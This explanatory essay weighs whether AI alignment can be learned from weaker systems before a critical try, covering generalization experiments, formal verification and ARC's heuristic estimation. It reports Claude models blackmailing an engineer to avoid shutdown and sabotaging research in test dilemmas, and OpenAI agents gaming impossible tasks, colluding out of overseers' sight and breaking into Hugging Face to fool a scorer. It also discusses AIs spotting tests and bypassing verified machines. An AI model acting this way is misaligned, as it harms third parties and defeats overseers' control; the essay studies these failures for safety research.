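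Christiano suggests animal breeding as a model. If people bred humans for friendliness, he thinks the results would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones kept running the programme carefully, it would plausibly break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities". This tentative conclusion concedes that the approach could fail for a superintelligence, which is by definition very far beyond current human abilities.

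Yudkowsky answers the argument about counting tries with the example of France in 1940, which was fighting Germany for the second time in a generation but for the first time with the technology of the Second World War. Even when change is gradual, people can learn from it only if they learn quickly enough to keep up. German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to study the first, work out what had changed since 1918 and rebuild its forts before the next arrived.

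A comment under Yudkowsky's essay frames the question better by treating being first as a matter of degree. Launching a rocket into orbit when no earlier rocket has left the atmosphere is clearly a first try. Sending a new crew to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip is hardly one, because only the crew is new. The commenter places the critical try closer to the rocket launch, because developers tend to change several things at once between one AI and the next. An AI that is running a whole research programme may also be able to tell that it is no longer being tested, and it may meet arguments that change its mind. "First" and "last" therefore describe the same system, and the disagreement is about how much it resembles the ones before it.

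### A dispute about amounts

Readers of the essay argued at length over whether Yudkowsky's critics had misrepresented him. One defender said that Yudkowsky had always asked whether people can learn enough, and that the critics had replaced this question with whether people can learn anything. Showing that people can learn something does not show that they can learn enough.

The defence is fair, but Yudkowsky still needs to estimate how much preparation is enough and how much people will get. Another commenter made this point, calling the disagreement quantitative and saying that nothing in the essay could determine the quantities. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier criticism of Yudkowsky was part of the argument, agreed. He thinks that each new level of AI ability brings some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can change that chance substantially.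 How much it changes depends on how long developers have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones in the ways that matter. In his view, Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation could fail but seldom engages with the best reasons for expecting it to help.

The strength of this case depends on the numbers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose developers build ten generations of AI, only the tenth of which could take over, and their alignment method has a 95% chance of still working at each new generation. If they never noticed a fault, the chance of having none in all ten generations would be 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If they instead found and repaired 80% of the faults in the first nine generations, each of those generations would have only a 1% chance of leaving a hidden fault, and the chance of success would be 0.99^9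 × 0.95, or about 0.87.

So learning from failure reduces the risk from 40% to 13%, even though nobody can repair a fault in the tenth generation. But the method may have only a 50% chance of working at the final step, because that is where an AI first stands to gain by turning on people. In that case the overall chance of success falls to 46%, and perfect work on the first nine generations would raise it only to 50%. Christiano expects the last step to be much like the others and Yudkowsky expects it to be very different, a disagreement about AI that comparisons with space probes and border forts can't settle.

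### Alignment training in new situations

Experiments can measure at least part of what carries over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), including Marks, studied a fault that Anthropic had found the year before. Its Claude models, like those of other companies, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

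They concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat. But this alignment training didn't carry over to a new situation, in which the models act on their own and use software tools.

Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They counted the training material in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

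| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the traps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar traps | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising. In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, so these conversations resemble the traps much less than the other examples do. They still worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test. The model trained on them also did best in a broader automated check for bad behaviour.

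Training on near-copies of the traps generalized much less well. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, this way, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, so the blackmail test alone would have been misleading evidence that the problem was solved.

The quality of the advice also mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote every answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as it did without any extra training. They have ideas about why their methods work but no full explanation, and they acknowledge that this limits how well they can predict what the methods will do in new settings.

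In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. None of this material was written with the traps in mind, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Similar gains in a smaller model lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, though that round used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it was a weak test of whether the gains would last. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

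Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested what models learn from examples of good behaviour. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents about a specification, a statement of how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. This gives developers a new way to influence what models learn from examples, but it also means that the examples alone didn't determine what these models learned.

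Christiano had conceded a more worrying version of this in 2022. He wrote that an AI above some level of ability might do well in training with almost any motives, because doing well preserves its influence over the world. Its good scores would then be weak evidence of its motives. Nothing in the Anthropic results suggests that Claude behaved well for this reason, but the misbehaviour rates alone aren't enough to rule this out.

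These experiments support learning from weaker systems. Alignment training can hold in situations quite unlike the training itself, and researchers found out by trial and error which kinds of training do. The evidence about stronger models is thinner. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has used the techniques on every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but its researchers have no systematic evidence on how the techniques scale. They state that Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough for alignment failures to be catastrophic, so no experiment reached the step that Yudkowsky worries about.

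### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two people to OpenAI, along with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a test of hacking skills turned into a real attack.

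Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, though nobody had meant to set impossible tasks. Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat. The agents found a place to leave messages for one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

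Within hours the agents could work out the hidden string for any task, so most of them didn't need to steal answers. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had found the string, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack gained them nothing.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's work on cheating and because they tended to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon took part. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

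People survived this failure and studied it, much as Christiano and Carlsmith had said they would. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" and traces it to specific faults, including cheating for reward, refusing to give up on impossible tasks and readily adopting other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI now rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and trains them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. It also paused some training and delayed its largest planned run.

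The same document contains a good deal of evidence about what carries over. OpenAI believes the forbidden messages grew out of training that had taught agents to work together with permission. The agents had learned to cooperate but had not learned where cooperation should stop. OpenAI also built a new test after the incident and found that a model's tendency to attack the computer systems around it could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This change of setting might have seemed minor, and its large effect happened to favour safety in the product the public uses.

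The timeline is a reason for caution. An agent left the first such message on 12 May, and by late May a team at OpenAI had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI's security staff removed some of the weaknesses and later rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally erased the board. By 8 July the agents had a new one. On 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI didn't connect them to the attack until 20 July. OpenAI therefore had about six weeks between the first clear signs and the break-in, and its first repair lasted a few days.

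Better science might not have helped much in those six weeks. The managers who handled the July outage didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI had not applied its existing system for monitoring models' written reasoning to these tests, and it says the current version would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. Christiano had predicted trouble of this kind. He thought the single try made the scientific problem only somewhat harder but the institutional problem vastly harder, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment and nothing forces them to solve it in time. The incident supports his diagnosis, which is worrying because the same sort of institution will face the critical try.

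By agreement with OpenAI, METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, though those answers would reveal the most about stronger systems. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of them, even though it was one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators. People trying to learn from such failures will increasingly depend on AI to explain them.

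### Results that would change minds

Neither side can run the decisive experiment, but both could learn from stricter versions of existing ones. Developers could choose an alignment method in advance, write down how often they expect a much stronger model to misbehave in situations nobody has trained it on, and then measure how often it does. One accurate forecast would mean little, but several in a row, across real changes in how companies build their models, should make Yudkowsky's side more hopeful, because they would show that people can predict what carries over from weaker models to stronger ones. A series of badly wrong forecasts should worry Christiano's side, especially if the errors grew as the models became more capable. Anthropic has already had Claude look for ways to use weak models as teachers for stronger ones, which is closer to this question than most tests of current models.

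Researchers could also vary how much a model could gain by misbehaving. Yudkowsky's argument about lending ten dollars predicts that an untrustworthy AI will behave well while the possible gain is small or its chances of success are poor, and worse as the gain or the chances increase. His analogy would be somewhat weaker if models that believed the situation was real still rarely misbehaved as the apparent gain grew from trivial to large. A steep rise in misbehaviour would make reassuring results from low-stakes tests much less useful. Even then, the tests could not include a real chance to take over.

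The faults behind the July break-in already provide a test of whether developers can learn from a serious failure. OpenAI has named them and is training against them. If its next few generations of models stop when a task is impossible and ignore instructions from unauthorised agents, including in settings unlike the hacking test, that will be good evidence that developers can. If the same faults return in forms that take longer to notice, developers will be falling behind. Christiano himself would rather not depend on repairs alone. He wrote in 2022 that no existing plan was likely to work without a lot of iteration, and that people would be much better off starting with a plan that looked like it could work on paper.

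## Whether the world and safety can be written down

In theory, guaranteed-safe AI works if people can correctly write down how the relevant part of the world behaves and which outcomes are safe. Critics accept that a computer can check a proof, but they doubt that anyone can supply a world model and a specification good enough for the proof to mean much, particularly where a mistake could not be undone.

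### Two gaps

Software engineers already face a smaller version of this difficulty. In 2025, Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on guaranteed-safe AI, described it as two gaps. The first is between a program and its specification, and it occurs when the program fails to do what the specification requires. The second is between the specification and the world, and it occurs when the program meets its specification but the engineers specified the wrong thing or relied on something untrue. A proof closes the first gap but does not narrow the second.

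By April 2026, for example, ten AI agents had written a file-compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, a language for both programs and machine-checked proofs. One of the main theorems covers every file d smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(d)) = d.

No amount of testing could cover all those files. But a pair of programs that left every file unchanged would also satisfy the equation. If users want smaller files in a standard format, someone has to state that requirement separately and prove that the programs meet it.

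*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author had Claude attack lean-zip. Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on varied and malformed inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It found two faults elsewhere, one of them in the unverified code that reads archive headers. A 156-byte file with a header listing exabytes of data could crash the program, because it tried to allocate memory for all of that data.

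The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. Its 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero after 2^64 − 1, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the sum is 23. The program then writes the incoming data into those 23 bytes and overwrites whatever lies beyond them. The proofs about lean-zip were valid, but they assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

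AI is making the first gap much easier to close. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) translates working cryptographic code into Lean and uses AI systems to help prove that the code matches its mathematical definition. As such proofs get easier, the value of a guarantee depends more on the second gap, which people can narrow only by studying the world and working out what they want.

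### The case against modelling the world

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that people can precisely model the behaviour of physical, digital and social systems. Andrew Dickson disputed this in 2024. His first example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain bugs in the onboard software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, according to one analysis Dickson cites. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

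Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules from which a computer could derive what will happen to a person. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations modeled two billion atoms in an unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage.

Complete rules would not be enough either, because predicting a system also requires knowing its present state. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would record only its structure.

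Omohundro replied that physicists have complete laws for everything in ordinary life in the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Another reader objected that nobody can calculate much about everyday objects from those laws. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and rely on experiments to choose them. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory would not know how water freezes under high pressure.

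Omohundro says engineers build models from a combination of physics and testing, and that better physics reduces the number of tests they need. He adds that a model built purely from tests can carry a guarantee if the test conditions match the conditions in which the model is used. This concession matters when there is only one critical try, because proofs were supposed to free people from relying on tests run under safe conditions. Where modellers lack good physics, they have to fit the world model to such tests, and distribution shift becomes a problem again.

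In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the more general objection that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He isn't opposed to rigorous methods, and maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test whether software has the properties they want. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen.

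Replacing one problem with another can still be worthwhile if the new one is easier. Nobody can measure an AI's motives, but if the AI controls only a tank of liquid, engineers can instead measure how fast the liquid heats up. They gain much less if the AI advises a government, because they then have to model how a society will respond.

### What a DNA synthesiser would have to prove

Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof that DNA made by a synthesiser, a machine that builds strands from a typed sequence, is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what some human DNA does, and by his account about 40% of the RNA is unknown too. They recently found RNA in the gut that assembles itself into regular shapes, and nobody understands why. The proof would also need quantum chemistry far beyond what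 researchers can now calculate.

Omohundro later answered that he and Tegmark had meant a machine that provably refuses to make any sequence not on a list approved by a biosafety board. The machine would not have to work out which sequences are safe. Engineers could plausibly prove that it refuses, because the proof is about a machine they designed. But Omohundro and Tegmark had asked in the original paper for designs that were "provably safe for humans", so the critics' reading was natural.

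Ammann suggests a specification between these two. A virus has to enter a human cell to infect it, so modellers could check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. Each check would need to model only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If, for illustration, a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have 3,000 on their surfaces, there are 90,000 pairs to check. That is a lot of chemistry to simulate, but far less than a whole body. Because the specification is an overapproximation, it would also forbid some useful gene therapies.

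| What the proof has to show | What the world model has to cover | How harm could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The DNA is safe for humans | Human bodies, and every use someone might make of the DNA | The definition of "safe" leaves out some harm |
| No virus made from it can enter a human cell | Viral proteins and the surfaces of human cells | The DNA lets bacteria make a toxin |
| The sequence is on an approved list | The machine itself | The board makes a mistake, or someone joins approved pieces into a dangerous whole |

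Checking pairs could also be unsound. Herpes viruses use several proteins together to enter a cell, and a check that considers one viral protein at a time might miss such a combination. An expert reviewer would probably notice this omission, but a hostile AI would look for one that the reviewers had missed.

A narrower specification makes the proof easier but leaves more of the safety to people. An approved list requires the board to know which sequences are dangerous, and it will also delay legitimate work on new ones. Hatfield-Dodds poses the exercise of writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on genetic changes that spread through wild populations. Even so, the list is the most promising of the three. If an AI invented a virus that no biologist had thought of, the machine would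 not make it, even if nobody understood why it was dangerous.

Dickson also argues that a buyer can't easily tell whether a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. The manufacturer might have made a mistake, or someone might have added a hidden part. Ammann proposes combining the proof with cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but engineers would also have to justify their assumptions about that hardware.

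### A sound model of a person

Ammann's main reply to the critics is that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact or complete. She gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers did it by adding three imaginary springs. The robot then beat some of its human opponents. But Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the spring model's error, so the robot is evidence that simple models can be useful but not that people can make them sound.

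She also argues that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that guaranteed-safe AI at least requires people to write them down. This is an advantage, because developers who train a model on ethical dilemmas and hope that the good behaviour carries over are making many assumptions that they haven't stated in a form others can check. Still, writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true, and Hatfield-Dodds could reply that threat modelling also makes assumptions explicit.

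Her third reply is that specifications can be narrow. Designers don't have to define human values if they can describe certain states that the system must never enter. Young (2025) supports this preference in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, using information theory to argue that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. Young works instead on limits that hardware enforces whatever the software does. Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, writes in a comment on *Provably Safe AI* that cryptographers took decades to define concepts that seem much simpler than the ones AI safety needs.

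None of these replies fully answers a question from one of Ammann's readers. Her targets include AIs that can model and exploit human psychology. The reader, who had done part of a doctorate on generating programs automatically, asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like.

One model that is easy to write down assumes that a person might do anything physically possible after reading any message. This model is sound but nearly useless, because if the reader works in a laboratory that stores smallpox, no message can pass the check. A more useful model has to rule out some responses. It might include the assumption, for example, that no message under 100 words will persuade a trained operator to open a certain valve. Psychologists could test this with skilled human persuaders and existing AIs. But the assumption has to hold for an AI more persuasive than any of them,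 and the critical try could be the first real test of that.

Designers can avoid the question by keeping the AI's words away from people. The AI might adjust an electricity grid within fixed limits, or be allowed to give an answer only when it can prove that no other answer is correct. The same reader asked what share of economically valuable work could be done this way. Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down co-authorship of the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, finds the advocacy frustrating for a related reason. Supporters point to closed, well-understood domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but say guarantees matter because current or near-future AI needs them. He notes that different people often make the two arguments, but the programme needs examples where guarantees are both feasible and needed. The synthesiser with an approved list is probably the best example so far.

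### A bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's "Provably Safe AI" includes in its list of useful projects a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". A lock has few parts, its mechanics are familiar, and many experts would gladly try to open it. If researchers can't write down a sound model of a lock, they are unlikely to manage one for a power station.

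Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, at the end of 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified lock design, the proof doesn't rule out mechanical picking, or fewer than three matching copies exist. Otherwise, experts who can study the design beforehand have until the end of 2027 to pick the lock, and Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail. The design has to allow at least a thousand different secure keys. Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

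Readers immediately asked what counts as picking a lock. One asked about a custom-built device that did something mechanical no locksmith would expect, and suggested excluding a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another asked about an electronic key that could feel the inside of the lock and change shape. A third thought that defining "pick" was a large part of the work and that an arbiter should judge the definition afterwards. Even trying every key is a problem, because a burglar with a thousand keys who spent ten seconds on each would get in in less than three hours.

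Goldhaber later put his chances of winning below 10%. He had expected at least one relevant project combining software and physical engineering to begin within six months, and none had. He didn't concede, because he was unsure how much AI alone might speed things up. By July 2026 neither of them had reported an outcome, and the deadline for the lock is the end of December. If Goldhaber loses because nobody seriously tried, that will be evidence that the programme has attracted little work, but only weak evidence that such a lock is impossible.

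A lock design shows how a designer can foresee an attack and still misjudge it. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) describes a lock that carries the key inside before testing it. A hobbyist inserted a blank key, turned it gently, filed it where the pins had left marks, and repeated this for more than an hour until the lock opened. The designer had included a plastic pin to defeat this technique, but it made little difference. Nobody had proved the lock secure, but any such proof would have depended on how the designer modelled the plastic pin.

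### What verified systems have achieved

The strongest evidence in favour of proofs comes from software under attack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a project in which DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid researchers to make vehicles much harder to hack. At the start, professional hackers had six weeks to break into a small commercial quadcopter. They took it over in flight, cut off the operator's control and crashed the operator's computer.

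The researchers then rewrote most of the quadcopter's software and proved several properties of the whole system:

- It is memory-safe, which rules out a large family of common attacks.
- It discards every message that is malformed or comes from someone without the right credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches it eventually has an effect on the motors.

The hackers got another six weeks with the new version and all its source code and design documents, but couldn't break in. They were not allowed to attack the hardware or touch the vehicle. The third property applies only to messages that arrive, so an enemy could still jam the radio. These properties also don't prevent an authorised operator from flying the quadcopter into a crowd.

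This result is much better than testing usually achieves, because the researchers chose carefully what to prove. Their specification described the software almost completely and left out the weather, the operator's intentions and the rest of the world.

The operating-system kernel seL4 is a similar success. A kernel is the core program that controls what all other programs may do, and seL4's developers have proved that its C code does what its specification requires. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains where the system could still fail and concludes that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". The developers assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and another 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. Their proof that secrets don't leak also assumes that the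 model includes every way information can get out, which they know is false. For example, a program might learn something about a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

A list this short greatly helps anyone deciding whether to trust the system, because they can see where to look, but an attacker can use it the same way. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that works on most memory chips. A program reads certain rows of memory repeatedly, and the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows that the program has no permission to access. Each read is legitimate in a model of the software. Omohundro thinks a full solution would probably need to model the chip's electromagnetic and material physics.

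The proof checker can have faults too. The July release notes for Lean (2026) describe a bug that let a malicious program trick the checker into accepting any theorem, including a false one. A researcher found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrustworthy proofs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes another bug, which let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. That disproof also got past a week-old version of the main independent checker. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. The checker is still the easiest part of a guaranteed-safe system to make reliable, because it is small and people can try to fool it as often as they like.

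Dougherty concludes from such weaknesses that proofs should be one layer of defence among several. He wants to use them to harden important software and limit what an untrusted AI can do. He doesn't try to specify human values or prove that an AI is "correct".

### Where the condition can be met

Proving that a system resists attack is much easier than proving that it does no damage elsewhere. One of Dickson's readers gave the example of a database server. To prove that attackers can't take over a program, engineers have to describe the program and its possible inputs. They would need a model of every server the program might contact, including undiscovered bugs, to prove that it will never trigger one of those bugs. Forbidding suspicious behaviour wouldn't help, because a series of ordinary requests could be enough to set off such a bug.

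The world model and specification can be good enough when engineers built the system themselves, the system has few connections to its surroundings, and they can describe its unsafe states in measurable terms. Kernels, encryption, the quadcopter's radio link and a synthesiser with an approved list meet these conditions. Electricity grids and factories are harder, but much of their physics is well understood and monitors can catch some errors in the model. We can't yet write a good enough model and specification for what new DNA will do in a body, or for what people will do after talking to a very persuasive AI.

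Most of the systems in the easier group can fail without killing everyone. If a verified drone crashes, its makers can study the wreck and improve the model, and engineers have good models of many machines because earlier ones broke. But a few of these systems, including DNA synthesisers, the controls on nuclear weapons and the computers that run a dangerous AI, could be involved in a failure that nobody survives. These machines work the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, so a proof about them could be very valuable at the critical try.

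An AI trying to take over could bypass the machines that people had verified. Even if a laboratory had a flawless proof about its synthesiser, the AI could persuade an employee to use an older, unverified one. Proofs can block particular routes to a takeover, but proving that no route remains would require a sound model of everything the AI could affect, including people.

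## Whether theory can reach learned networks

Engineers could prove properties of the seL4 kernel and the quadcopter software because people had written every line for a purpose. Nobody writes the weights of a trained network this way, so critics of both theoretical programmes object that the mathematics covers hand-written programs and idealised agents, while the AI at the critical try will almost certainly be a learned system.

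### Bounds on a network's output

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and applies a simple function to each sum. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Engineers can prove something about many inputs at once by replacing each number with an interval that is sure to contain it. For example, if x is between 0 and 1 and y is between 2 and 3, then x + y is between 2 and 4. They carry these intervals through to the last layer. If the final interval contains no unsafe value, the network is safe for every input in the starting range.

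The intervals usually become far too wide, for the same reason that simple bounds on Omohundro's x − x give [−1, 1] instead of 0. Most of the numbers in a network layer depend on the same inputs, so treating them as unrelated causes this error at every step.

If a layer turns x and y into (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, two such layers in a row give back x and y exactly. So if both numbers start between −1 and 1, they are between −1 and 1 again after 20 layers. But each layer widens the calculated interval by a factor of √2, so after 20 layers it runs from −1,024 to 1,024. The interval grows faster when layers are wider. A layer that mixes 256 numbers in the same way widens it by a factor of 16, so after four such layers it runs from −65,536 to 65,536.

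Engineers can get tighter bounds by cutting the starting range into pieces and treating each piece separately. With ten pieces, the bound on x − x shrinks to ±0.1. But cutting every input's range into ten would give 10^20 pieces for a network with 20 inputs, and even a small photograph supplies thousands of inputs. Most proofs about networks therefore cover only slight changes to particular inputs, such as a little noise in one photograph, and are little help with situations nobody has thought of.

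### What a short proof costs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what procedure it carries out. Someone who knows that procedure also knows which dependencies matter, and might use that knowledge to write a short proof that covers all the network's inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a toy task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

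Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest. On average the networks were right 99.92% of the time, and they all used much the same method. A transformer's attention step sets how much weight each item gets. In these networks, a number got about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller whole number, so the largest outweighed the others and the network copied it.

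Gross and colleagues then devised 102 proof strategies. Each one calculates, from a network's weights, an accuracy that the network is certain to reach.

| What the proof does | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on all 17 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Splits the network into three parts and checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
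| Also uses the explanation of how each part works | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for quantities that the parts share | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the network made the proofs millions of times shorter, but the shortest proofs guarantee much less than the network achieves. The last two rows differ because of the x − x problem. Suppose a proof requires the lowest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimizing each part separately may use one value of y for f and another for g, which can't happen in the network. The correction doubled the guarantee by moving the part of g that depends only on y over to f, where the proof can handle it together with x.

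It only works where somebody has understood the structure. A trained network also contains many small irregularities that look like noise. In practice they mostly cancel out, but a proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way unless someone can show why they don't. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why the irregularities cancel out.

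They took the results as early evidence that understanding shortens proofs, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for judging explanations of networks. Dougherty was much less hopeful about it as a route to safety. In 2025 he called the original paper approximately a negative result, because the proofs already required a lot of resources for a toy problem and would require far too many for anything like a leading model. He now considers all attempts to verify the learned component itself a non-starter.

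His reading seems right for the systems that matter here. The toy networks had a single layer and lacked parts that every large language model has. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible inputs, so checking them all is impossible. The property being proved, "gives the largest number", is also easy to define, unlike most of what people would want to prove about a powerful AI.

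### Estimates without proof

Gross and colleagues suggested that one way to continue is to study how the noise typically behaves instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made this its main project. ARC looks for heuristic arguments, which estimate what a network will do by reasoning from its weights. Such an argument treats quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to. The estimate can be wrong, but anyone who finds a missing dependency can add it to improve the estimate.

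The layers that mix 256 numbers show what this gains. Suppose the inputs vary independently with a variance of 1. Each output adds up 256 inputs, each divided by 16, so its variance is 256 × 1/256 = 1. The typical size of the numbers therefore stays the same through every layer, while the interval grew to ±65,536. For x − x, the estimate has to include the covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together:

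Var(x − x) = Var(x) + Var(x) − 2 Cov(x, x) = 0.

Leaving out the covariance would wrongly give twice the variance of x, but the error is easy to correct once someone points it out.

Developers can already estimate what a network does by running it on random inputs, but this works badly for rare catastrophes. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Developers would need about 10^18 random inputs to see it once. If they know the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability from about a million inputs and multiply the results.

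Another reason to read the weights instead of running the network is that an intelligent AI may recognise a staged situation as a test. ARC would like to know whether there are unusual situations in which an AI would undermine human control, and estimating this from the weights gives the AI no test to recognise. This directly addresses the single-try argument's claim that safe tests differ from dangerous situations because they are safe.

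ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that makes such estimates at least as accurate as sampling. Averaging the outputs of 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. An estimator given the explanation should do at least as well in the same time. People wouldn't have to understand the explanation, which might be as large as the network and just as unreadable. ARC hopes that a second procedure can build it up during training, using about as much computing as the training itself.

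### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's main result so far concerns untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the average output over random inputs of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of network. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and, without running the network, approximates the means, variances, covariances and more complicated joint statistics of the activations layer by layer.

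For a network of width n, sampling to an accuracy of ε takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the new method takes n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of layers, a certain range of accuracies and activation functions simpler than ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the method outperformed sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

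The advantage was larger for rare events. Testing N random inputs reveals almost nothing about events with a probability far below 1/N. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new method used a similar amount of arithmetic to this testing and sometimes came within 30% of the right answer for probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N. The researchers also trained one network to imitate another using only such estimates, but this worked no better than ordinary training.

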